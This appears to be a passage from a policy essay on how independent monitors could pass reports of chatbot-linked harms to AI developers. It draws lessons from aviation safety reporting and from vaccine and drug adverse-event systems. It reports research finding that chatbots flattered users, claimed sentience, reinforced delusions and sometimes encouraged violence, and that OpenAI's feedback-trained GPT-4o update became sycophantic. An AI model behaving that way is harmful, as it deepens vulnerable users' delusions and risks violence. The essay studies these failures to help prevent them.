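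There were 391,562 messages, too many to read closely, so the researchers read samples, drew up 53 categories of message and cut them to 28. They then used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to score every message against these categories, with the three preceding messages as context. On 560 messages that the researchers also labelled themselves, Gemini's labels matched those of the majority of researchers 77.9% of the time. The researchers also read every message that Gemini had flagged as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 of the 81 suicidal flags and 82 of the 133 violent ones, so more than a third of the flags for violence were false alarms.

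More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic by the study's definition, which is broad enough to include restating what the user had just said. The chatbots gave the user or the user's ideas grand significance in 37.5% of their messages, and claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2%. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their own messages. After a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help 56.4% of the time. After a user expressed violent thoughts, it discouraged violence only 16.7% of the time. The paper gives two figures for how often it encouraged violence, 17% and 33.3%, without explaining the difference.

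The full text also let the researchers study order and timing. In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too. Conversations went on more than twice as long after a romantic message, though people already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to write one. Some replies make sense only in sequence, and an engineer could not work out that sequence from a ticked box marked "violence". For example, one user wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend, and the chatbot suggested that he try to bring her back first and then take revenge if he still wanted to.

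The study has no comparison group, so it cannot show that flattery is more common in conversations that end badly than in ordinary ones. It had only 19 participants, all of whom chose to come forward, and their logs may be incomplete. Most had not given their age or sex, and the researchers had no diagnoses. The researchers also could not determine which model nine of the participants had used. Even a transcript of thousands of messages can lack this information, which the developer could look up in seconds.

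### What many short reports can show

Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, argue for collecting many reports about one system instead of studying a few in depth. Under their proposal, people who use or are affected by a system report their experiences, an organisation pools the reports over time, and patterns in them lead to action. A hundred similar bad experiences probably have a common cause, whereas one may be a fluke.

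Individual reports can contain very little detail. In one hypothetical example, people refused loans by a bank tell a campaign group only their demographic details and that they suspect discrimination. No single report would prove discrimination, but together they could show that the bank turns down financially healthy Black applicants unusually often. In a real case, Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, asked YouTube users to report videos they regretted watching. It found that YouTube's recommendations disproportionately led users to these videos and that the problem was worst for people who did not speak English. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed anything as a result.

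Of the 185 reports in the King's College London study, only 86 gave the month when the harm began, and most of those months fell between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that OpenAI released its sycophantic version of GPT-4o that April, that ChatGPT began to remember material across conversations in the same month, and that more people were using chatbots. The Human Line Project's form opened in August 2025, during heavy press coverage, which may have drawn in recent cases. Questions about the model version and whether memory was on would have helped OpenAI work out which change to undo, because the dates only narrow down which months to examine.

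Short reports are also weak evidence of what the chatbot did. The King's team found a clear description of the chatbot validating the person's beliefs in only 50 of the 102 reports with delusions. In the Stanford-led study, every user received messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its abilities or its sentience. The two studies measured different things in different people, but part of the gap probably arises because relatives filling in a short form describe the person and not the chatbot. Morrin and colleagues warn that an outcome may have occurred even if a report leaves it out.

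### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release a faulty GPT-4o update. The results of its standard tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone than about flattery. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The company weighed the good results against a few testers' unease and released the update.

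The update finished reaching users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, the company had concluded from complaints and internal signals that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Afterwards it said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process.

User feedback had also helped cause the fault. ChatGPT users can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a reply, and OpenAI had started using those clicks as an additional reward in training. People tend to like replies that agree with them, so the clicks probably made the model more agreeable. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A click shows whether somebody liked a reply at that moment, whereas the complaints online included the replies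 themselves, so anyone could see what was wrong.

Dai and colleagues think these complaints worked partly by luck. Flattery affected nearly everyone and made for funny screenshots, and Twitter's likes and reposts roughly showed how many people agreed. Around the same time, people on Reddit were describing relatives who had developed spiritual delusions while using ChatGPT, in some cases for weeks. Those posts produced no comparable response from OpenAI that spring. The problem was harder to fix because no single update had caused it, but the researchers also suspect that Reddit's long personal stories were easier to treat as isolated cases. The paramedic's sister has a story of this kind, and a monitor can group it with similar ones.

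### Substitutes for the full transcript

A monitor that wants the developer to fix the fault without handing over 400 pages could instead send a pointer to the conversation in the developer's own records. This would give engineers the most to work with, since those records may also include the system prompt, the stored memory and the filter's decisions. But it would also lead the company to the paramedic's account, which raises the question of whether his sister can consent to that for him. A pointer is also useless to a second company whose chatbot may have the same flaw.

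Even if the record still exists, it may be off limits for some purposes. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out Temporary Chats. If the paramedic had opted out, a developer with similar rules could look into his case but might not turn it into a test. The monitor also has no way to check the developer's work if the company replies that it found nothing unusual.

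A less intrusive option is to ask the developer to search all its logs for a pattern, without naming anyone. Anthropic has tried something like this with outside research partners. The partners wrote the questions, practised on a public collection of chats, and had Anthropic run the analysis on its own users' conversations. The company checked the proposals for legal risk but said it did not steer them towards flattering results. A monitor could ask how often users' beliefs become more extreme over several weeks of conversation. The answer would not expose the paramedic or his sister, but it also would not reveal who ended up in hospital, and a company can decline to run the search.

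The monitor could instead write a new conversation that shows the same failure. It would replace the paramedic with, say, a warehouse worker in another country, still let the delusion build gradually, and check whether the chatbot still went along with it. If the chatbot did, the developer would have a working example of the flaw and would not need to know whether the original events took place. The monitor could also send the new conversation to every company whose chatbot failed in the same way.

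It is hard to know which details to keep in a reconstruction. If the brother's delusion grew out of his work with patients, a character who works in a warehouse might never set off the same replies, but one who works in a hospital might make him recognisable. Six weeks of conversation is too much to write by hand, and simulated users behave oddly. In one of the tests by Kirgis and colleagues, the simulated user called a crisis line, rode in an ambulance and arrived at hospital, apparently typing to GPT-5 the whole time. Moore, Mock and colleagues found that real logs are so specific to each person's circumstances that simulations may struggle to match them. If the reconstruction produces only sensible replies, the developer may have fixed the fault, or the monitor may have removed whatever triggered it.

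Finally, the monitor could keep the transcript, run the test itself and send only the scores. It might choose 40 points in the 400 pages, have the current model reply ten times at each, and report that the model affirmed the delusion in 120 of the 400 replies. After the developer made a change, the monitor could run the test again. The developer could not train its model on the test, because it would never have seen the transcript.

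To get a reply from a company's model, the monitor normally has to send the conversation to the company's servers, so the paramedic's words would reach the developer anyway. The contract might forbid the company to keep or read them, but the monitor would have to trust the company to comply. The monitor could avoid this if the company let outsiders run the model on computers the company could not inspect. Stanford's *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support*, a policy paper by several of the same researchers, calls for a law requiring developers to give external auditors access to their models, though it does not specify this arrangement.

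A test through the API may also cover a different product from the one the paramedic used, and it would not include what ChatGPT or a similar chatbot had remembered about him. Scores are good for comparing versions and companies and for checking whether a fix worked, but they are much less useful to an engineer who is still looking for the cause. A developer that saw a result of 120 out of 400 would know it had a problem and would then ask what the user had written.

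The monitor could first send a structured summary, without any of the conversation, and decide later how much more to share. The summary would give the dates of use, the app or website, whether the brother paid for a subscription and whether memory was on. His sister could probably find all of this in his account. If the developer replied that it could not reproduce the failure, the monitor could ask what it had tried and what was missing. That would be hard to answer for a developer that had not tried anything, and the answer might show that only twenty messages are needed.

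## Confidential reporting in aviation

A monitor can question someone who reports harm only while it knows who they are, but the longer it keeps the person's name, the more likely the name is to leak. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs for American aviation, has dealt with this problem since 1976. Its staff keep each person's name until they have no more questions, then return it to that person and pass on only the rest of the report. A body that works this way is called a confidential intermediary. Britain, Canada, Japan, Brazil and other countries have set up aviation systems on the same model.

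### Why NASA receives the reports

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an air traffic controller's clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) explains, there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. United also told the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which "said it didn't know what to do with the information", according to Linda Connell, a former director of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), interviewed in *Safety through confidentiality*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA.

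In spring 1975 the FAA set up its own reporting programme and offered to waive some penalties for people who used it. Connell says it received no reports in six months. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, traces distrust of the FAA partly to its earlier study of near collisions, whose participants believed that the agency had manipulated or left out their data. The FAA had also run a reporting scheme for near collisions from 1968 to 1971, but it withdrew immunity after about a year and gave up the scheme because reports became so scarce.

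The main airline pilots' union told the FAA that another organization would have to receive reports, and suggested NASA. NASA already had researchers studying human error and had no power to punish pilots. The two agencies signed an agreement in August 1975, and NASA began accepting reports in April 1976.

Eisenbraun writes that the number of reports then rose about tenfold, which does not quite fit Connell's recollection that there had been none before. The FAA had already offered to waive penalties, so the change in who received the reports probably accounts for much of the increase. Pilots' and controllers' organisations also began recommending the system to their members after the FAA agreed to keep the names of airlines and aircraft models out of the database.

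### From the form to the public database

In a September 2025 filing, NASA estimated that its Aviation Safety Reporting System would receive about 126,000 reports a year. The people who wrote them would send 18,900 directly to NASA. Airlines would forward the other 107,100 from their internal reporting systems, so employers would have 85% of the reports before NASA did.

NASA's staff first check the reports for accidents and crimes, which they handle separately. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts then read each report within five working days and decide how urgent it is. If a pilot and a controller both report the same event, the analysts combine their accounts in one record. Most of the analysts have worked as pilots, controllers or mechanics, and NASA does not let them hold a continuing job with the FAA or an airline.

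The top of the form is an identification strip with the reporter's name, address and telephone numbers, which an analyst who needs to know more can use to call the reporter. In 1979 about 16% of reports needed a call, and analysts reached roughly 70% of those reporters. Reynard, a former director of the system, says in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that the system's mandate forbids analysts from calling anyone else to check the story, and that it has no money for investigations anyway. The rule keeps colleagues and employers from learning about a report through an analyst's questions, but it also prevents NASA from confirming what it publishes.

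NASA then stamps the strip with the date and time, returns it to the reporter as a receipt, and keeps no copy. The analysts delete the names of people and companies from the rest of the report, make dates and times less exact, and often replace airport names with "ZZZ". *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Hooey, 2021) describes this as manual work that depends on each report's context. Finally, NASA destroys the original. The FAA says nobody has breached the system's confidentiality while NASA has run it.

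Only a minority of reports reach the public database, about 7% according to AOPA and less than 20% according to the FAA. NASA also prints extracts in a monthly newsletter, *CALLBACK*. In NASA's *Aviation Maintenance Heroes* (2026), for example, a mechanic describes a Boeing 767 that had needed eight changes of the same wheel. Someone had crossed the brake lines of two wheels, so the anti-skid system was releasing the wrong brake. Any airline with a 767 that keeps damaging one tyre can learn from the report without knowing who wrote it.

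### Who receives the alerts

When a report describes a hazard that somebody could remove, NASA sends a warning without waiting for the report to appear in the database. It sends an Alert Bulletin for urgent hazards and a For Your Information notice for less urgent ones, and it discusses some of them with the FAA in a monthly conference call. In March 2026, NASA received 10,711 reports and issued 44 alerts.

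Aircraft manufacturers received 35% of the alerts in 2007, the FAA 35% and airports 30%, according to a presentation by NASA (2008). One FAA office also gets a copy of every alert. By 2007 NASA was naming aircraft models, in alerts about a brake and steering unit on the Airbus A320 and the crew's oxygen on the Boeing 737-800. NASA's later briefing doesn't break down the recipients, but about 23% of the alerts from 2014 to 2023 concerned aircraft systems, avionics or engines, which a manufacturer would often be best placed to fix.

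NASA cannot require anyone to act on an alert. Between 1999 and 2007, it issued 2,159 alerts and recorded the following responses.

| Response | Number |
|---|---|
| Took action because of the alert | 250 |
| Disputed the facts | 140 |
| Began action because of the alert but had not finished | 101 |
| Had begun action before the alert arrived | 89 |
| Still investigating | 60 |
| Had too little information to act | 51 |
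| Accepted the facts but saw no problem | 51 |
| NASA expected no response | 42 |
| Had no authority over the matter | 30 |
| Agreed but could not resolve it | 28 |

NASA knew of 351 cases in which an alert had led someone to act or start acting, about one for every six alerts. Others may have acted without telling NASA.

Manufacturers seem to have replied least often. An older edition of NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* gives an overall response rate of 35% for 2006, but 55% for recipients other than manufacturers. If manufacturers received about a third of the alerts that year, as they did in 2007, they answered almost none of them. The overall rate was lower than the rate for non-manufacturers in every year from 1999 to 2006. Manufacturers might have feared lawsuits or preferred to deal directly with the airlines, but NASA's figures don't show whether either was the reason.

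Alerts can be more specific than the public record. In 2023 NASA sent one about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles International Airport, and the airport promised to enlarge and move a painted X. The airport could not have done this if the alert had given the location as "ZZZ". NASA therefore tells the people who can fix a hazard the place or the aircraft model, but withholds the reporter's identity from them, as it does from everyone else.

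### What protection a reporter gets

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the current circular on the system, sets out two protections. The FAA will not use a report, or anything derived from it, in an enforcement action unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. This promise has been a binding regulation since 1979. The FAA also promises not to ask NASA for reports or for anything that would identify the people in them.

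The other protection matters when the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, for instance from a controller. It can still investigate and formally find that a pilot broke a rule. However, it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if all of these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or an FAA action that reveals a lack of qualification or competence.
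- The FAA has not found, in any earlier enforcement action, that the person committed a violation in the five years before the event.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they became aware of it or should have.

The returned identification strip supplies that proof. Air traffic controllers have a separate programme with its own terms.

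The waiver was originally much broader. Until 1979, one person's report protected everybody involved in the event. Langhorne Bond, who then headed the FAA, wanted to abolish the waiver. He told Congress that it had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in two years, during which the agency completed 324. At least one airline had handed its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. Bond added that the FAA already knew about most of the problems in the reports.

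Pilots' groups and members of Congress objected, and the two sides settled on the narrower version. ASRS was then receiving about 5,000 reports a year, so the program evidently survived the less generous waiver. Reynard thought such a system could succeed without waiving penalties, but not without promising to keep reports out of enforcement. According to AOPA, about 42% of reports don't involve a broken rule.

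None of this protection applies to accidents or crimes. NASA refers reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates them, and reports of crimes to the Justice Department. The FAA receives both, and NASA doesn't remove the names before forwarding them. The form tells people not to use it for such events, and Reynard says the staff notify anyone whose report they forward.

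Australia's scheme, REPCON, has slightly different limits on confidentiality. It belongs to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), which investigates accidents. On its *REPCON* page, the ATSB promises to protect personal information about the reporter and anyone the report mentions, but it does not guarantee confidentiality for crimes or serious and imminent threats to health or life. Passengers can also report, according to the ATSB's *REPCON confidential reporting means safer flying*, and the scheme passes concerns to both the industry and the regulator.

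### What the reports have achieved

ASRS has received more than 2.3 million reports in fifty years. It costs about $3 million a year to run, or roughly $24 a report at the current volume. NASA credits ASRS with considerable influence on the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which restricts non-essential cockpit activity during critical parts of a flight. It also says ASRS contributed to collision-avoidance equipment and to the way airlines train crews to work together. These are NASA's claims about its own system, and many other people worked on the same changes.

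Smaller fixes are easier to trace. In the late 1970s, a controller near Las Vegas cleared a pilot to descend to 3,500 feet on a moonless night. The pilot asked for the minimum safe altitude at least three times before learning that it was 4,800 feet. Someone else had already reported a similar instruction. NASA alerted the FAA, which changed its procedures. More recently, pilots reported that mirrors at a solar power plant in the California desert were dazzling them. NASA issued an alert, the complaints reached the state's energy commission, and the operators eventually turned the mirrors so that they no longer scattered light into the sky. Connell says complaints then fell.

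NASA admits that nobody can count the crashes these changes prevented. The number of reports is no substitute for that count, because it changes for reasons other than safety. Reports to ASRS fell 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, as the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. Much of the long rise from 400 reports a month to more than 10,000 came from airlines forwarding their files. People also file reports to protect themselves, and several may report the same event.

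Charles Billings, a NASA researcher who helped to found the system, thought its value lay in careful study of what people wrote, "not in quantitative knowledge one can gain from counting adverse events" (quoted in Hooey). Counts are also a poor guide for a harm monitor, since the number of reports it receives can jump after a newspaper article. If it tells a developer that it has forty cases, the developer learns that at least forty people wrote in, but almost nothing about how many of the chatbot's users have come to harm.

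### Whether the comparison holds for AI

Pilots who write to NASA are often reporting their own mistakes. Reynard found human error in more than 70% of the reports, and most reporters were frank about their own part. A pilot may be the only person who knows why they misread a chart, so the FAA gives up some of its power to punish in exchange for the explanation.

The paramedic and his sister have nothing comparable to confess, and no regulator is going to fine them for using a chatbot, so a waiver of penalties is worth nothing to them. The developer may be at fault, but it did not write the report, and waiving its penalties because a customer's sister complained would reward the wrong party. An engineer who suspects that a change they made to the model is hurting people would be much closer to the pilot's position. But Hooey stresses that ASRS is not a whistleblowing system, so a system like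 it would suit an engineer who wanted other people to learn from a mistake, not one who wanted to expose an employer.

Chatbot users have some reason to fear the developer, which can close their accounts or call the police. A developer could promise not to act against anyone because of a forwarded report, a modest version of the FAA's promise. But pilots did not trust the FAA's assurances until another agency held their names, and people who believe a chatbot company is watching them may be harder to convince.

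The exclusion of accidents is a bigger difficulty. Eisenbraun notes that the legal definition of an accident covers events with deaths, serious injuries or substantial damage. By that standard, the paramedic's admission to hospital looks more like an accident than an incident. A monitor that copied ASRS exactly would remove the sister's report at the first screening and send it to the authorities with both names attached. It would do the same with many of the reports that the Human Line Project collected, including the four about people who had died by suicide.

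Excluding accidents makes sense in aviation because they have their own investigators and compulsory reports. NASA can therefore concentrate on events in which nobody got hurt and people are more willing to talk. The AI counterpart that some people have proposed would have to decide what to do with serious cases. If it excluded them, it would lose much of what harm monitors now receive. It would still receive reports of milder cases, such as one in which a sister noticed her brother's delusions in the second week and persuaded him to stop using the AI.

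Aviation reports also contain different evidence from third-party reports of AI harm. An experienced pilot can explain a near miss in a few paragraphs, and anyone can inspect the taxiway. The paramedic's sister was not part of the conversations and cannot explain why the chatbot replied as it did. It is also much easier to anonymize a few paragraphs about a runway than six weeks of conversations in which a man shares his thoughts.

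Aviation offers only weak evidence on whether AI developers would act on reports from a monitor. The FAA and the airports did fix problems, but neither is much like a company that built a faulty product. Aircraft makers are the closest match to AI developers, and they seem to have been the least likely to reply.

Some of the system's methods would still work for AI. The most important is letting people report to somebody who has no power over them, which matters most to those who would never write to the company. Developers could still help by forwarding complaints to a monitor, just as most ASRS reports now come through airlines. Allan Brooks's emails to OpenAI's support desk would then have reached someone whose job was to study them. Reynard also thought it important to answer reporters. In his time NASA sent back the strip with a letter of thanks, the latest newsletter and, where possible,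 a personal note from the analyst.

Calling people back would be just as useful, since the researchers at King's College London could not fill the gaps in their reports. Before removing the names, a monitor could call the paramedic's sister and ask which app her brother used, whether its memory was on, and whether he knew that she had written.

Unlike NASA, though, the monitor might want to keep the contact details. The brother may be well enough in six months to say what he wants done with his conversations, and someone would need to know how to reach him. The monitor could keep the details in a separate file that the people studying the reports cannot open.

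NASA publishes what it learns to the whole industry, which was the system's purpose from the start. In autumn 1974, United's pilots knew of a danger in the approach to Dulles that TWA's pilots did not know about. Chatbot companies are in a similar position today because they rarely seem to share reports with one another. A monitor could publicly describe how the chatbot failed in the paramedic's case, without mentioning the man, so that every company could test its own chatbot for the same fault.

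## Reports about vaccines and medicines

NASA publishes only a small share of its aviation reports. The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), the American register of vaccine side effects, is much more open. It has taken reports from anyone since 1990, and the government publishes nearly all of the first report about each patient, leaving out details such as the name. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses drugs and vaccines in the United States, set a closer precedent for a harm monitor with its handling of reports about medicines. From 1993 to 2020 it sent some of the reports it received straight to the company that made the drug.

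### What the vaccine register collects and publishes

The FDA runs VAERS jointly with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency. Patients, relatives and doctors can report a health problem that followed a vaccination, whether or not they think the vaccine caused it. According to the VAERS website, healthcare professionals must report certain problems, and manufacturers must report every problem they learn of.

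The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 requires doctors and vaccine manufacturers to report certain events that follow vaccination. *Recording and reporting of information*, the Act's reporting section in the U.S. Code, covers any event on an official table of vaccine injuries that occurs within seven days of a dose, or within a longer period if the table sets one. It also covers any reaction that the package insert gives as a reason not to use the vaccine again. Each report must include the manufacturer and the lot number, which identifies the batch.

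The Act limits identifying information to "the name, street address, and telephone number" of the vaccinated person and their legal representative, plus the person's medical records about the vaccination. Only those two people can obtain this information. Everything else is public, including the illness, its symptoms, a death, the date, town and state of the vaccination, and the name of the doctor or nurse who gave it. Under a rule like this, a report about the paramedic would omit his name and address but include his illness, the dates and his town of 30,000 people, so his colleagues could probably identify him.

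When a report describes a serious event, VAERS staff ask for more information, such as health records. CDC's *About VAERS and the Collected Data* explains that government analysts use the corrected version of the report, while the public database keeps the initial one. So if hospital records show that a patient fell ill before the vaccination, someone who downloads the public file won't see that correction.

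Until May 2025, the two agencies' public files included only the first report for each patient, vaccine and dose. They now also include the first report from each additional source, so if a mother and a doctor both describe one child's seizure, both accounts appear. The agencies warn that this makes the number of cases seem to have grown, even though the added reports describe cases already in the files. A harm monitor would have the same problem if the paramedic recovered and sent in his own account after his sister's.

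### What a count of reports can show

A report to VAERS shows that someone fell ill after a vaccination, which can happen by chance. *The Vaccine Adverse Events Reporting System* (2025), a briefing by the US Congressional Research Service, lists three numbers that researchers need and the public database lacks: how many people actually had the problem after vaccination, how many received the vaccine, and how often the problem occurs without the vaccine.

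Suppose ten million people receive a vaccine, and a certain illness normally affects 12 in every 100,000 people each year. About 23 of the ten million would fall ill in the week after their injection even if the vaccine were harmless. If VAERS received 20 reports and every patient had reported, there would have been no more cases than expected. If only one patient in four had reported, there would have been about 80 cases, more than three times as many as expected.

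The same calculation applies to chatbots. Some of the people who become psychotic while using one would have become psychotic anyway. Unlike a monitor, the developer knows how many people use the product and for how long, which is a reason to send it even a bare count of cases if it is willing to do the calculation and publish the result.

Analysts can still find useful patterns without these numbers. They look for problems that are new, that cluster around one batch or place, or that make up an unusually large share of the reports about one vaccine. If 3% of the reports about a new vaccine mention fainting, compared with 1% for other vaccines, the difference may deserve a closer look, though a television story about fainting could also have caused it. CDC and FDA investigate these signals with other systems, including one that uses health records and therefore depends less on who chooses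 to file a report.

VAERS produced its best-known signal in 1999. That July, CDC described 15 infants who had developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another and blocks it. All had received RotaShield, the first licensed rotavirus vaccine. CDC recommended postponing further doses while it investigated, but did not treat the reports as proof. Studies comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated infants confirmed the risk, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine later that year. The physician Jake Scott recounts the episode in *HHS says it wants better evidence on vaccine injuries* (2026), an opinion piece published by CIDRAP, a research centre at the University of Minnesota.

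Fifteen reports were enough because somebody was ready to act on them and then test them. A monitor with 15 similar reports about a chatbot could similarly ask for a temporary change, such as turning off a memory feature, followed by a proper comparison. However, the monitor has no power to recommend a pause to every doctor in the country, and the developer holds most of the data needed for the comparison.

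### How people misread the open data

During the Covid-19 vaccinations, opponents of the vaccines quoted the number of deaths reported to VAERS as the number the vaccines had caused. Vaccine providers had to report any death after a Covid vaccination, whatever they believed the cause to be, and many of the first people vaccinated were old or ill, so thousands of reports were bound to follow. CDC's *About the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* explains that most reported events turn out not to be associated with vaccination.

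Warnings haven't solved this, even though anyone who opens the CDC's database must first click to confirm that they have read about its limits. On 11 March 2026, the FDA added a second way to access the reports when it launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), a single platform for reports about the products it regulates. The agency had been processing about six million reports a year in seven databases. It expects the new platform to save about $120 million over five years and to publish reports as they arrive instead of every three months.

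AEMS, the FDA's new database of adverse event reports, displays data from the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) but hasn't changed how people report to VAERS. In *The FDA’s New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database* (2026), Michelle Fiscus, chief medical officer of an association of immunization managers, notes that the new dashboard is easier to use than the CDC's older one but shows much less about what happened to each patient. Fiscus expects more people to look at the data and more to claim vaccine injuries that the data cannot establish.

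The people in charge of the register can also change. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who founded an anti-vaccine group before he became health secretary, has long wanted to alter VAERS. BioSpace's *RFK Jr. Eyes Changes to Vaccines Injury Surveillance System to Deduce ‘Culprit’* links this to the departure of Peter Marks, the FDA's top vaccine official. Aboulenein (2026) reported for Reuters, in *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries*, that Kennedy's department proposed in October 2026 to pay doctors for reporting suspected injuries to VAERS. The department also said it would require electronic health records to capture such injuries.

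Scott welcomes easier reporting, but objects that the payments would raise the number of recorded injuries whether or not more people were hurt. In November, CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, announced a policy that may be narrower. It pays doctors separately for the time they spend diagnosing, treating and counselling patients with vaccine side effects, but the announcement doesn't mention a fee for filing a report.

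If a harm monitor published everything, every developer could read the reports, and none could pretend they didn't exist. But a raw count of "chatbot deaths" would spread much faster than the explanation of why nobody should treat it as a true count of such deaths, and the monitor couldn't take it back. Sending reports to a developer privately avoids that problem but lets the developer decide what anyone else learns.

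### The MedWatch to Manufacturer Program

MedWatch is the FDA's system for reports about medicines, devices and other medical products. Most drug reports (about 95%, according to a set of FDA training slides) come through manufacturers, who hear from patients and doctors and must pass on what they learn. The rest come directly from patients and health professionals, so the manufacturer may not know about them. In 1993 the FDA set up the MedWatch to Manufacturer Program to send companies some of these direct reports.

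The FDA mailed a copy of a report to the manufacturer only if it met every one of the conditions that FDA (2007) set out:

- The drug had an active ingredient never before sold in the United States, or was an important new biologic (a medicine made from living material).
- The person who reported had ticked a box for a serious outcome.
- That person had used the standard form for voluntary reports and had not refused to let the manufacturer know their name.
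- The manufacturer had enrolled the drug in the program.

Each drug stayed in the program for the rest of the year of its approval and the next three calendar years. Trials before approval are usually too small to find rare side effects, so a company is most likely to learn something from a new report during these years. The FDA would make exceptions for some older drugs.

The FDA mailed the reports without evaluating them first. A report counted as serious if a doctor had ticked "life-threatening". This reduced the work and avoided delaying reports while officials decided whether the drug was to blame. The manufacturer received an allegation and had to investigate it.

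To enrol, a company sent a signed letter naming one employee who would receive all its reports. The company promised to follow up each report as the regulations required, and to keep the names of reporters and patients confidential. The follow-up helps to explain the condition about names, because a company that wanted to know the dose, or what else the patient was taking, needed someone to call.

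A harm monitor could copy most of this arrangement in a one-page agreement with a developer. The developer would name a member of its safety team to receive reports and promise to investigate them, and the monitor would send reports without first proving them. The time limit would matter less because chatbots don't stay in use as long as drugs; OpenAI, for example, retired GPT-4o less than two years after releasing it.

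The promises would be harder to copy for AI. Drug companies made theirs to the FDA, which can take a product off the market, and the law already required most of what they promised. An AI developer that ignored a monitor's reports would risk only bad publicity and the end of the arrangement, which it might not value.

### Why the FDA stopped sending reports

The FDA closed the program on 31 July 2020. FDA's *MedWatch to Manufacturer Program* explains that since 2017 companies had been able to search and download reports from a public dashboard, including reports people had sent directly to the agency. What the dashboard gave companies was quite different from what the program had given them.

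| | MedWatch to Manufacturer Program | Public dashboard in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs covered | New ones, for three to four years | New and old |
| Who could see the reports | The enrolled manufacturer | Anyone |
| How a company got them | The FDA mailed copies to a named employee | The company searched, and the FDA added data every three months |
| Description of what happened | In the copied report | Only by a freedom of information request |
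| Name of someone to call | Yes | No |

The dashboard covered more, including ten-year-old drugs and competitors' products, and outside researchers could use it to check a company's conclusions. The FDA also said companies would get the information at least as quickly, according to Pharmaceutical Outsourcing's *FDA Announces the Retirement of the MedWatch to Manufacturers Program*.

The narrative, which is the reporter's own description of the event, disappeared. It can identify people, so somebody has to check it before release. Under FDA's *Instructions for Requesting Individual Case Reports*, anyone who wants a narrative must ask for a redacted copy through the Freedom of Information Act. A company therefore had to find a case on the dashboard, note its number, request the text and wait. It also had to decide to check the dashboard, whereas a letter arrives without the company looking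 for it.

The loss was probably small for medicines, because manufacturers already received most reports themselves and could question the people who had sent them. The FDA can also still share details of a particular report with a manufacturer to investigate it. It is hard to be sure, though, because the FDA did not say how many reports it had mailed or whether any had led to a warning or a withdrawal.

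A dashboard for AI harms would lose much more information. The paramedic's row might read "chatbot, male, 34, delusions, hospital admission", and an engineer couldn't reproduce the problem from that. The useful part is the missing narrative, which the FDA won't publish without checking it first, even when it is only a few paragraphs long. The FDA now lists AI-based redaction tools among the features of AEMS, and these may reduce the work of checking.

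VAERS, by contrast, lets anyone read the free-text descriptions in American reports. But at the request of European regulators, CDC and FDA have removed the descriptions, medical histories and some other fields from foreign reports.

### Access for manufacturers in Europe and Britain

European regulators let manufacturers read individual case reports. The European Medicines Agency's database, EudraVigilance, collects reports from national regulators and companies. Since November 2017, manufacturers, which have to investigate the reports, have been able to download those about their own active substances, including the narratives. The public website offers totals and brief listings of cases, without the narratives.

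The company doesn't get a telephone number, so if it needs to know more about a particular patient, it is supposed to explain why to whoever sent the report to the database. The sender is often a national regulator, which can then ask the doctor or patient. Britain's Yellow Card scheme also takes reports from patients, carers and health professionals. The medicines regulator that runs it passes individual cases to manufacturers without the names of the patient or the reporter.

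This arrangement suits the paramedic's case better than the American one does. The monitor could send the developer a summary without names and relay the developer's questions to the sister. She would never have to deal with the developer, and the monitor would know whether it had asked anything. The weakness is delay, since every question has to pass through a small organization with other work to do.

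### Keeping names out of court

Once the FDA had shared a report with a manufacturer, someone suing the company could use discovery to find out who had filed it and which patients it described. Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can make the other hand over documents. State laws differed on whether these identities could be obtained this way. The FDA feared that doctors would stop reporting, including to the agency itself, if they knew that a plaintiff's lawyer might get their reports from a manufacturer.

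The FDA's *Protecting the Identities of Reporters of Adverse Events and Patients* (1995) bars the agency and manufacturers from revealing the identity of a voluntary reporter, or of anyone else associated with an adverse event, in response to "a request, demand, or order". The rule covers medicines, biologics and medical devices, and overrides state and local laws that would permit or require disclosure. It remains in force in the Code of Federal Regulations under *Personnel, medical, and similar files*.

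The definition of identifying information is much wider than the one in the 1986 Act. It includes the name, address and institution and "any other information that would lead to the identities" of the people involved. There are three exceptions:

1. The reporter and the patient (or the patient's legal representative) both consent in writing. Neither the FDA nor the manufacturer has to ask them.
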